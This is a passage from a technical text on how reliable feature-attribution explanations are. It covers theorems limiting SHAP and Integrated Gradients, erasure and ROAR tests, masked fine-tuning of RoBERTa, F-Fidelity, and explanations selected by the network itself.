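Bilodeau and colleagues proved a stronger result about methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, with $f(b)$ averaged if there are several baselines. They call a method linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

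Suppose a user wants to know how the prediction score behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its real value, with the other features fixed. The user considers two possible behaviours, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, for example a rising score and a falling one. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to choose between them. The rule's *specificity* is its lowest probability of choosing $g^{(0)}$ across all models that behave that way, and its *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of choosing $g^{(1)}$ across all models that behave the other way. For every complete and linear method and every rule,

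$$\text{specificity} \;\le\; 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, since its specificity and sensitivity are both 1/2. So in the worst case, an attribution of this kind is no more useful than guessing.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously over a range wider than the interval being studied, and some of the baseline values fall in this range but outside the interval. Second, the set of possible models includes every function that follows the chosen behaviour inside the interval and is piecewise linear with two pieces outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

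The fertiliser model has a single feature, so completeness forces the score to equal $f(x) - f(b)$. At $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, both $x(3-x)$ and the straight line $x$ get a score of 2. Adding a little fertiliser at that point lowers the first function and raises the second, and nobody can tell which from the score. The proof generalizes this by showing that, for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour and receives that number for feature $j$ from every complete and linear method. SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree about the feature on such a model, but nobody can tell from their shared score what a small change would do.

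The theorem concerns what users can infer about changes near the input, not disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey summarize it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, the removal effect or LIME, which are not complete in general. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently small changes, users can reliably tell from the plain gradient whether a model is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing.

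Because a worst case might be rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of simple models, $ax^n - x$ with $n \ge 2$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, if the average of $x^n$ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope for between 25 and 50 percent of the models.

They found similar problems in trained networks. For each of five tabular and three image datasets, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They then varied single features by up to 10 percent of their range and recorded the true effect on the output. In separate tasks, they used the explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments.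 The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. These tasks involve small changes, which favour methods that measure slopes, so the results don't show how well SHAP or Integrated Gradients predicts the effect of removing a feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and, where possible, answering it by running the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 percent. This assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change with its input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the approach is practical only for narrow questions.

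### When an explanation narrows down the model

An attribution can be correct and still tell its reader very little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much a person learns about a model from an explanation after already seeing the prediction. The person starts by knowing only that the model belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$. The prediction at $x_0$ narrows this to the functions with the same value there, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation narrows it further to the functions that also have the same explanation at $x_0$, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if

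$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}), \qquad R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i).$$

$R_n$ is the *Rademacher complexity*, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is computed by drawing $n$ random inputs $x_i$, giving each a random label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and measuring how closely the best function in the class can fit these labels. An explanation that leaves this flexibility unchanged does not constrain what the model does on other inputs.

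By this definition, a gradient is not informative if the model is known only to be differentiable and to have outputs between −1 and 1. Any such function can be altered in a tiny region around $x_0$ to have any slope there, without changing its values at the sampled points. The same is true of functions that stay close to a straight line, because tiny ripples can determine the slope. A gradient becomes informative if the class of functions limits both the gradient's size and how quickly it changes, but not if the class limits only the size.

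SHAP explanations depend on the model's behaviour over a much larger region, but they have a similar problem. They are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but are informative for trees of limited depth once $n$ is large enough. They are also not informative for sums of one-feature functions if each function is a tree of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such a model, measured from that feature's average contribution.

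In this last case, the SHAP values are accurate for the input being explained but don't constrain the model's behaviour elsewhere, so an explanation can be uninformative without being wrong. The result also depends on what is known beforehand. Trained networks probably form a much smaller class than all differentiable functions, but nobody has described that class precisely, so the theorems can't establish how informative a particular network's gradient is.

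Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish additional guarantees with an explanation. For example, a developer could certify that within a radius $r$ of the input, the gradient changes by no more than $\delta$ times the distance moved. This guarantee makes a gradient informative for all differentiable functions whose slopes have a known bound. The guarantee also limits curvature, which in turn limits the gap between a slope and a removal effect.

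### Reliability as successful prediction

Madsen and colleagues propose a definition of faithfulness that includes the user's question. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a set of interventions (changes to the input, such as replacing a token with a mask) and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions.

- **Effect prediction.** The scores forecast the effect of every intervention in the set to within $\xi$. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the prediction score and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the change implied by the attribution, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$.
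- **Validity.** The model's training included inputs altered in this way, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

The detailed version of the definition requires the forecast $\hat{\Delta}$ to come from the scores alone, without running the model on the altered input. An analyst who masks "superb", runs the model and records a fall of 3.0 has already measured the removal effect of "superb". Reporting 3.0 as a forecast of the same masking gives zero error by construction, which leaves only validity in question.

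Effect prediction is a real test when the attribution has to go beyond the measurement behind it. A gradient must forecast a removal from a slope. Single removal effects must forecast what happens when several features disappear together. In the review with "superb" and "excellent", adding up the scores of the removed words gives these forecasts:

| | Remove "superb" | Remove both words |
|---|---|---|
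| Actual fall in the score | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast from gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast from single removal effects | 0 (already measured) | 0 |
| Forecast from Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1 |

No attribution can predict the effects of all these removals correctly, because each word would need a score of 0 and the two scores would have to add up to 1. The smallest possible worst-case error is 1/3, which occurs when each word has a score of 1/3. Whether a faithful attribution exists therefore depends on the model, the set of interventions and the tolerance, as well as on the method, so a low score for effect prediction isn't always due to the method.

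Sarpong and Commey describe a related measure called *infidelity*, which averages the squared error of such forecasts over a distribution of changes to the input. The best attribution depends on that distribution. If it contains only single removals, the best scores for "superb" and "excellent" are 0 and 0. If it contains only the joint removal, any two scores that add up to 1 give zero error. If it gives equal weight to removing "superb", removing "excellent" and removing both, the best scores are 1/3 each.

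### Erasure, retraining and planted answers

Most tests of faithfulness check how an attribution ranks features instead of checking exact forecasts. An *erasure test* masks the highest-ranked features and measures how far the prediction score or accuracy falls. If the ranking is useful, the fall should be larger than when the same number of random features are masked. A variant keeps only the top features and checks how much of the prediction remains. Neither test needs a human to say which features should matter, but missingness bias can distort the results of both.

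ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to avoid this problem. The tester masks the top-ranked share of features in every example, trains a new model on the masked data, and measures its accuracy, then repeats the process with randomly chosen features. Because the new models trained on masked inputs, those inputs are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy is much lower without the top-ranked features than without the random ones, the top-ranked features carry information about the answer. Testing each share of features requires training new models from scratch, so researchers have mostly used ROAR on a small scale.

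ROAR also changes the model being tested. Suppose the original classifier relies only on "superb", but "excellent" appears in the same reviews. An accurate attribution ranks "superb" first. After the tester masks that word, the retrained model learns to use "excellent" and loses no accuracy, so the attribution looks wrong. A recursive form of ROAR addresses this by masking a small share of the features, retraining, computing attributions from the new model, and repeating. The second round would identify and mask "excellent", and accuracy would then fall. This version evaluates the attribution method on a series of models, so it helps in choosing a method but doesn't establish that the attribution for the original model was right.

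Another approach is to build a model whose behaviour is partly known. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text classifiers in which the experimenter inserts an artificial clue into the training data, such as a word that signals the label. The experimenter verifies that the trained model uses the clue and then checks whether an attribution ranks it near the top. If the word appears in only some of the training texts, the model was trained on texts with and without it, so removing it doesn't create an unfamiliar input. However, a planted word may be much easier to find than the subtle combinations of features that a model learns by itself.

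A weaker check with a known answer is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones. An attribution that barely changes can't be describing what the network learned, though one that does change may still give an inaccurate ranking. Sarpong and Commey report that the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed this test, while guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient as it moves backwards through the network, failed.

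These tests don't always favour the same methods, so choosing a test raises the same problem as choosing an explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which several faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with each other, and the method ranked highest by one measure often ranked last by another.

### Whether masking tests favour masking methods

An erasure test that masks one feature at a time will always favour the removal effect if both use the same baseline, because the removal effect ranks features by the quantity that the test measures. This advantage can disappear when the test removes larger groups of features. Ancona and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients overtook the removal effect after about 20 pixels had been removed.

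Han and colleagues used a neural network that predicts life expectancy to show how much the test's design matters. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the prediction little if the method is good. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, the removal effect, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The results were consistent on a dataset of credit applications, and when they altered the highest-ranked features. Replacing features with zero favoured two gradient-based methods as well as the masking-based ones, so that test is biased towards methods that measure contributions relative to zero.

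A test that sets features to zero suits a user who wants to know what happens when a feature becomes zero, and a method that does badly on it is unsuitable for that purpose. The result is misleading only if someone presents it as evidence that masking-based explanations are better in general.

A more serious problem is that the method and the test can share an error. ResNet-50 tended to mistake photographs with black patches for crossword puzzles. If blackening a certain patch triggers this mistake, the removal effect gives the patch a high score, and an erasure test that uses black patches confirms the score. Comparing the result with random masking doesn't solve this, because the method has selected the patches that cause the largest reaction. A test that replaces patches with something other than black is more likely to expose the error.

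In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the replacement matters for seven language models, most with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tested two attributions, the gradient and one that uses the model's *attention weights*, which control how much each token draws on the others. For each text, they kept the 20 percent of tokens that the attribution ranked highest and measured how much of the original prediction those tokens preserved. In their example, a review scores 0.78 in full, 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 when empty. The two words preserve $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50)$, or 79 percent, of the prediction.

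They then repeated the measurement with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of these sets that the attribution beat, so chance would give 50 percent. They removed the remaining tokens in two ways, by deleting them and by *retrieval infill*, which replaced them with passages from other examples after filtering out words that strongly indicate a label.

The largest difference occurred with Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The attention-based attribution had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion but 42.6 percent with infill. The gradient's win rate was almost the same, at 83.7 percent with deletion and 83.4 percent with infill. Someone who used deletion would conclude that attention was slightly more faithful than the gradient, while someone who used infill would conclude that it was far less faithful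 than the gradient and worse than chance.

This case is an outlier. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median gap for attention was 1.7 percentage points and the mean was 4.6. Deletion gave the higher win rate in 67 percent of these combinations. On long film reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for most models. For Llama-3.2, the attention win rate was 71.3 percent with deletion and 91.8 percent with infill. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded input, while infill keeps the review at its natural length.

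Some rankings also did worse than chance in the comparison with random tokens. With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and attribution had a win rate below 50 percent, and most of these used the gradient. In one example, the gradient ranked "a" and "movie" above "gorgeous" and "seductive". A ranking can also look sensible to people without being faithful. On e-SNLI, win rates in the three models tested had almost no correlation with how well the attributions matched the words human annotators marked.

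ICE shows that changing only the method of removal can reverse the verdict on the same attribution and model. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting the results from both methods of removal and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. They support this with a few cases where the answer seemed clear. In four of these, gradient attribution selected words like "a" over words of praise or criticism and had a win rate of zero under both methods. But two kinds of removal can share an error, just as two explanations can. ICE also doesn't include a masking-based attribution, so it can't show how much a masking test favours such methods.

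When the results conflict, neither deletion nor infill is an obvious standard. Deletion can leave fragments that were probably rare in the model's training data, and infill surrounds the remaining words with unrelated text that may contain its own evidence. The validity condition suggests preferring whichever kind of removal the model has learned to handle, but Basu and Chakraborty note that any such intervention creates inputs the models were not trained on.

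## Fine-tuning with random masks

Measuring a removal effect requires the model's score on an input with part of it removed, but ordinary training does not include such inputs. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) added them during fine-tuning, the stage in which a developer adapts a pretrained language model to a task such as sentiment classification. They call their method *masked fine-tuning*.

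The experiments used RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. It already has a mask token, but its training prepares it poorly for an erasure test, which masks up to 100 percent of the tokens. Pretraining of this kind usually masks only 12 or 15 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning masks none, so the model is likely to lose what it learned about the mask token.

### The procedure

1. In each mini-batch, the small group of examples that the model processes before an update of its weights, the software leaves half of the examples complete. For each example in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent, with all rates equally likely, and replaces each token with the mask token with that probability. The labels stay the same.
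2. The software makes two copies of the validation set, the held-out examples used to decide which stage of training to keep. One copy stays complete and the other gets random masks, so the selected version has to do well on both.
3. A statistical test called MaSF checks whether masked test inputs look unusual to the trained model.
4. The erasure test runs on that same model, without retraining.

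Drawing the masking rate uniformly at random makes every number of masked tokens equally likely, from 0 to 100 in a text of 100 tokens. If the rate were always 50 percent, such a text would nearly always have between 35 and 65 masked tokens, and the model would hardly ever see one that was almost complete or almost entirely masked.

This choice also has a connection to the Shapley value. Take one token in a text of $d$ tokens. The probability that the software masks a particular set of $m$ other tokens and leaves the remaining $d-1-m$ visible is

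$$\int_0^1 r^m(1-r)^{d-1-m}\,dr = \frac{m!\,(d-1-m)!}{d!},$$

which is exactly the weight of that case in the Shapley formula. The masked half of the training data therefore contains the inputs behind a Shapley value in the right proportions. The removal effect depends on texts with exactly one masked token. These make up one in $d+1$ of the masked examples, or about 1 percent for a text of 100 tokens.

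To explain language models, two earlier groups had trained them on masked inputs. According to Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, Hase and colleagues (2021) trained models to handle a fixed number of masked tokens. Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, applied a similar idea to causal language models, which predict each token from the ones before it. Both groups wanted explanations that list the few most important tokens, but neither tested whether the masked inputs were in-distribution.

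MaSF, short for Max-Simes-Fisher, comes from work on image classifiers by Matan and colleagues (2022). It compares the network's internal activity on a new text with its activity on validation texts that were randomly masked in the same way as the training data. For each dimension of each layer, MaSF takes the largest value across the text's tokens and calculates a p-value from how extreme it is among the validation texts. This gives thousands of p-values for a single text, some of which will be small by chance. Simes's method combines them within each layer, Fisher's method combines the results across layers, and a last step combines the results for all the test texts. A final p-value below 5 percent counts as evidence that the inputs are out-of-distribution. A higher one does not prove that they are in-distribution, because the test can only find evidence against that.

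Madsen, Reddy and Chandar ran the MaSF test on texts masked in the order given by each attribution. Passing the test with random masks would not have been enough, since tokens chosen by attribution are not random.

The erasure test masks the 10 percent of tokens that the attribution ranks highest, recomputes the attribution on the masked text, masks another 10 percent, and continues until no token is visible. This is the recursive form of ROAR without the retraining. Let $x_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the model's performance at that step, and $b_i$ its performance when the same share of random tokens is masked. The score is the area between the two curves:

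$$\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{i+1}-x_i)\bigl[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\bigr]$$

A score of 12 percent means accuracy was 12 points lower than with random masking, averaged over all masking levels. A negative score means the attribution was worse than chance at identifying important tokens.

### What a model learns from random masks

Training on masked texts gives the masked scores a definite meaning. Let $S$ be the set of visible tokens, $x_S$ their values, and $q(y \mid S, x_S)$ the probability that the model assigns to label $y$. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln q$ for the correct label. Over all examples that look the same to the model after masking, this average is

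$$-\sum_y P(y \mid S, x_S)\,\ln q(y \mid S, x_S).$$

It is smallest when $q$ equals $P(y \mid S, x_S)$, the true frequency of each label among those examples. Bayes' rule splits this frequency into two factors:

$$P(y \mid S, x_S) = P(y \mid x_S)\,\frac{P(S \mid x_S, y)}{P(S \mid x_S)}$$

The fraction measures what the pattern of the mask reveals about the label. In masked fine-tuning, the software draws the masks without regard to the text or the label, so the fraction is 1 and the best prediction is simply

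$$q^*(y \mid S, x_S) = P(y \mid x_S).$$

For a review with "superb" masked, the ideal model therefore gives the share of positive reviews among those with the same visible words. If every word is masked, it gives the share of positive reviews overall, apart from what the length of the text reveals. The removal effect becomes

$$r_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$. This is the evidence for the label that disappears with the token. An earlier section split the removal effect into the role of the feature and the model's reaction to the replacement. For a model that has learned $q^*$, the reaction is zero.

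If the prediction score is the log-probability of the correct label, the removal effect of a token position, averaged over the data, is the *conditional mutual information* between the token there and the label. This quantity from information theory measures how much the token reveals about the label when the other tokens are already known.

A real model only approximates $q^*$ because its training data and capacity are limited. Averaged over all texts, $P(y \mid x_S)$ equals the label's overall frequency at any masking rate, so the model's average probability for each class should stay the same as more tokens are masked. This is easy to check. The share of texts for which a class is the most likely can still change, as in the earlier example of patient records with every entry removed.

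### The conditional reading of absence

This ideal model implements the conditional reading of absence. If its scores on complete texts are correct, its score on a masked text is its average score over all complete texts that share the visible words.

The lender's model from an earlier section scored applicants on home ownership and ignored their buildings insurance. Suppose the lender retrains it with random masks and squared error. The best prediction under squared error is an average, so an auditor would find that the model's attributions now match the conditional ones given earlier. Insurance would have a Shapley value of 2 and a removal effect of 0.

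Masked training has also changed the model, which now uses the insurance column whenever ownership is missing. The Shapley value of 2 correctly includes this behaviour, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether insurance affects decisions on complete applications. The removal effect is the right measure for that question.

### Two near-synonyms

Valid masked scores do not make the methods agree. Suppose a review contains "gripping" and "thrilling", and a perfectly trained model gives these probabilities that the review is positive:

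| Visible | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Both words | 0.95 |
| Either word alone | 0.90 |
| Neither word | 0.50 |

Masking either word alone lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, so each removal effect is 0.05. In the Shapley calculation, a word gets a credit of 0.40 if it is added first and 0.05 if it is added second, which averages to 0.225. The Shapley values add up to 0.45, the full effect of the two words, while the removal effects add up to 0.10.

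Reviewers who find a film gripping often find it thrilling too, so the second word adds little evidence, and a model that gave it more weight would make worse predictions. This redundancy comes from how people write reviews, whereas the earlier example with "superb" and "excellent" used a function with an artificial cap.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the review also contains a third word, "funny", and removing it always lowers the probability by 0.10, whichever of the other two words are visible. Its removal effect and Shapley value are then both 0.10, so it ranks above both synonyms by removal effect but below them by Shapley value. This happens even though the model was trained on all these masked inputs and all its probabilities are correct.

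The size of the difference also depends on whether the prediction score is a probability or a logit. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which gives 2.94, 2.20 and 0 for the three rows of the table. On this scale, each removal effect is 0.75 and each Shapley value is 1.47, so the Shapley value is about 2 times the removal effect instead of 4.5 times.

The example also shows why the erasure test recomputes the attribution after each round. After "gripping" is masked, the removal effect of "thrilling" rises from 0.05 to 0.40. If the attribution were computed only once, "thrilling" would stay near the bottom of the list, and the test would underestimate how well removal effects can guide masking.

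### Slopes after masked training

Masked fine-tuning constrains the model's scores at the corners of the cube described earlier, where each token is either present or masked. As the corner-point argument showed, the scores can be correct at every corner no matter what the slopes are at the full input.

Another problem with Integrated Gradients in these experiments is that its path doesn't start at a masked text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used a vector of zeros as the baseline, with 20 points along the path. If a developer started the path from the mask token's embedding instead, both ends would be kinds of input used in training, and by completeness the attributions would add up to the difference between the model's scores for those two inputs. But how that total is divided among the tokens would still depend on the points in between, which don't correspond to any training text.

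Masked fine-tuning might still improve gradient-based explanations as a side effect. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out that it makes a model robust to missing information, and that gradient-based methods have worked better on robust image classifiers.

### Results with RoBERTa

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 355 million parameters, on 16 classification datasets, using five random seeds for each run. Average performance on unmasked texts was as good as after ordinary fine-tuning, and some tasks improved slightly. The unmasked half of each mini-batch was necessary, because masking every example lowered performance and often made training unstable.

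Masked fine-tuning was sometimes unstable. On bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, two datasets of artificial stories with questions, up to three of the five runs with the larger model failed to converge. The reported averages across datasets exclude these runs. Training also needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar kept RoBERTa's default settings and expect that tuning them would help with both problems.

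Fully masked texts provide a simple check, because a model given no words should do at least as well as always predicting the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning matched it. MaSF gave a similar result at intermediate masking rates. Masked texts, including those masked according to an attribution, were consistently in-distribution only after masked fine-tuning.

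There were exceptions for both kinds of fine-tuning. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the model with ordinary fine-tuning seems to have retained some ability to handle the mask token, perhaps because it trained on only about 7,500 examples. On a few datasets, including bAbI-2, MaSF rejected fully masked texts even after masked fine-tuning, although the model performed as expected on them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar think this happened because the validation data contained few fully masked texts.

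The table gives the smaller model's erasure scores on bAbI-2 and on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. An *unsigned* attribution ranks tokens by the size of their effect, and a *signed* one puts tokens that support the label first and tokens that oppose it last.

| Attribution | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 7.1 | 27.3 |
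| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Removal effect, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Removal effect, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search, signed | 56.4 | 41.1 |

The gradient's score of 12.2 on SST2 is not comparable with the signed removal effect's 51.6, because a signed ranking can push the model towards the wrong label. In "Dull plot, superb acting", a signed ranking masks "superb" and "acting" first, leaving "Dull plot", which the model classifies as negative. An unsigned ranking masks "superb" and "dull" first, and the remaining words hardly favour either label. On SST2, an attribution that immediately reduced accuracy to its fully masked level would score about 30. A score of 51.6 is possible only if the model is wrong more often than it would be by guessing.

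On SST2, the removal effect scored higher than Integrated Gradients in both the unsigned versions (16.6 to 13.7) and the signed versions (51.6 to 31.8). On bAbI-2, the signed versions scored practically the same. With the smaller model, the signed removal effect scored higher than signed Integrated Gradients on 15 of the 16 datasets. The gap was widest on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, at 52.0 to 8.1.

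Madsen, Reddy and Chandar conclude that masking-based attributions are consistently more faithful than gradient-based ones, but their unsigned results are less uniform. On a dataset that uses hospital records to diagnose anaemia, the plain gradient scored higher than the unsigned removal effect, 23.8 to 18.9. It also scored higher on the IMDB film reviews, 24.9 to 20.7, although the confidence intervals overlapped and the order was reversed with the larger model. The texts in both datasets are long and likely to repeat their evidence, so masking one mention may change the prediction as little as masking one of two synonyms.

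Signed gradient times input did worse than random masking on SST2 and several other datasets. Integrated Gradients scored much better, which suggests that the gradient at the full input still predicted the effect of masking poorly, even in a model trained to handle masks.

Beam search looks for the masking order that does the most damage. At each step it tries masking each remaining token and keeps the ten best sequences. A high score is expected because it optimises the quantity that the test measures. The removal effect has a similar advantage, because the software recomputes it after every round with the same mask token that the test uses. Masked fine-tuning removes one reason to distrust this test, which is that the attribution and the test might both reflect the model's strange behaviour on masked inputs, but defining importance by masking is still circular.

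These methods are also slow. For the smaller model on IMDB, computing the removal effects took about 25 hours on one GPU, compared with 34 minutes for the gradient. Beam search was not feasible on IMDB or the other datasets with long texts.

### The missing comparison

The experiments do not show directly that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, because Madsen, Reddy and Chandar did not report erasure scores for the same attributions on models with ordinary fine-tuning. They omitted these scores because masked inputs are out-of-distribution for such models, which would make the scores invalid.

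They compare these results indirectly with earlier ones from the recursive form of ROAR. On SST2, the gradient scored 40.4% with masked fine-tuning and 26.1% with ROAR, where 100% is the score for an immediate fall to the fully masked level. They call the comparison imperfect because the models differ and ROAR's retraining can leak the correct label. A higher score might also mean that the new model relies on fewer words, which would make its predictions easier to explain with any method.

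A planted clue, as described in the previous section, could provide a fairer test. Without masking anything, an experimenter could check how often each attribution finds the planted word in each kind of model.

Masked fine-tuning also has to be planned before training. Someone who receives a finished model can compute attributions from it but can't fine-tune it with masks without changing it. The benefit is that the tested model is the one people use, and its masked scores meet the validity condition from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* because its training included masked contexts.

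### Fine-tuning a copy for the evaluation

If a model is already in use, an analyst can fine-tune a copy and leave the original unchanged. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *F-Fidelity* as a way to compare attributions of the original. They train the copy on inputs with random parts removed, up to a maximum share $\beta$. They then use the same copy to evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each one.

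The evaluation removes a random selection of the top-ranked features instead of all of them, and never more than the copy has seen removed in training. If the attribution marks $s$ of $d$ features as important and the analyst wants to remove a share $\alpha$ of these, the number removed is

$$\min(\alpha s,\; \beta d).$$

For a text of 200 tokens with $\beta = 0.1$, $s = 50$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the intended number is 25 but the limit is 20, so only 20 tokens are removed. This is the same amount as in the training masks, but the locations differ because the removed tokens all come from the top of the ranking.

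The limit can also be used to estimate how many features matter. Once the number removed reaches its maximum, a larger $s$ spreads the same removals over more features, including unimportant ones, so accuracy falls less. Zheng and colleagues assume that features come in groups whose members are interchangeable, and prove that, for a Shapley ranking, the average fall in accuracy increases until $s$ reaches the size of the most important group and eventually decreases. Real words and pixels are not interchangeable in this way.

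To test the method, Zheng and colleagues took an explanation they assumed was good and made worse versions by adding noise, up to 100 percent. A sound evaluation should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlation with that order when the evaluation removed the top-ranked features from a ResNet's inputs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. A correlation of 1 means the correct order, and −1 means the reverse. SmoothGrad squared averages squared gradients, and Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions.

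| Evaluation | SmoothGrad squared | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary erasure | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With Grad-CAM, ordinary erasure and ROAR ranked the noisier explanations first. The third row helps separate the causes of the improvement. Removing only part of the top-ranked features was enough to improve the result for SmoothGrad squared. For Grad-CAM, the correlation became positive only with both fine-tuning and the limit on removals, and the order was still only partly correct. When the evaluation removed the lowest-ranked features instead, all four methods recovered the correct order.

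The results on text are less informative. With an LSTM on SST2, ordinary erasure already ranked the versions perfectly, which left nothing to improve.

The main weakness of this approach is that it measures the copy rather than the original model. Like a model retrained for ROAR, the copy may learn to use clues that the original ignores, so an accurate attribution of the original can get a low score. Masked fine-tuning avoids this problem by using one model for both purposes, but users have to accept a changed model.

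### Masks chosen by the explanation

Random masks remove important and unimportant features alike. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, object that it is unclear which features to mask and how many, and that hiding critical ones may harm the model's performance. The RoBERTa results suggest that leaving half of each mini-batch unmasked can avoid this harm. Bassan and colleagues instead trained a network to choose the mask itself.

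Their network has two outputs. One is the usual prediction, and the other gives each feature a number between 0 and 1. Features with a number of at least 0.5 form the explanation, a *sufficient reason*, meaning a set of features that preserves the prediction when the others change. During training, the software replaces all the other features and runs the network a second time. The loss has three terms:

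$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises wrong predictions on complete inputs, $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises a second prediction that differs from the first, and $L_{\text{card}}$ penalises large explanations. The replacement can be a fixed baseline such as the mask token, a random sample, or the most damaging small change an attack can find.

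With BERT and the mask token, the new method's explanations for IMDB reviews kept 29 percent of the tokens and preserved the prediction in 98.1 percent of cases. SIS, a post-hoc method that searches for a set of tokens that preserves an ordinary model's prediction, kept 23 percent of the tokens and preserved the prediction in 97.9 percent of cases. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the new method preserved 95.9 percent of predictions and SIS 49.3 percent, but the new method kept three times as many tokens. The new method produced an explanation in about a thousandth of a second, while SIS took 15 to 23 seconds.

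Accuracy fell by less than 1 percent on the language tasks and by 4.7 percent on ImageNet, and the second run through the network doubled the computation needed for training. The comparisons of faithfulness use different models as well as different methods, so they do not show how well SIS would do on a model trained with masks.

A mask that depends on the input can also give away the answer. The fraction in Bayes' rule,

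$$\frac{P(S \mid x_S, y)}{P(S \mid x_S)},$$

is 1 for random masks, but it need not be when the network selects $S$ after reading the whole text. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and the explanation always consists of a single "the", which is no evidence for either label. If the network keeps the first "the" in 90 percent of positive reviews and in 10 percent of negative ones, and otherwise keeps the last, then a visible first "the" makes a positive label 90 percent likely. The prediction survives the masking because the position of the visible word encodes it.

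None of the three terms in the loss penalises such a code. $L_{\text{faith}}$ rewards any explanation from which the network can recover its first prediction, and $L_{\text{card}}$ rewards a short one. This does not show that Bassan and colleagues' networks use such a code, but some of their explanations are very small. On handwritten digits with randomly sampled replacements, the explanations kept 0.65 percent of the image, about five of 784 pixels, and preserved the prediction 99 percent of the time. A few well-chosen pixels might be enough, or the choice of pixels might carry part of the answer. The faithfulness score cannot distinguish these two cases.

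A second model trained with random masks could help show whether the original network's prediction comes from the five visible pixels or from the pattern of the mask. This model has learned to ignore the pattern, so it can use only the visible content. If it recovers the prediction from the same five pixels, they are sufficient evidence. If it fails, the pattern is a likely explanation for the original prediction.

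ROAR has the same weakness, because it retrains models on masks that an attribution selected. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Rong and colleagues (2022) showing that the shape of the removed area can reveal an image's class. Masked fine-tuning also applies attribution-selected masks in its erasure test, but only after training, so the model cannot have learned to predict the class from their shape.

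### Generative language models

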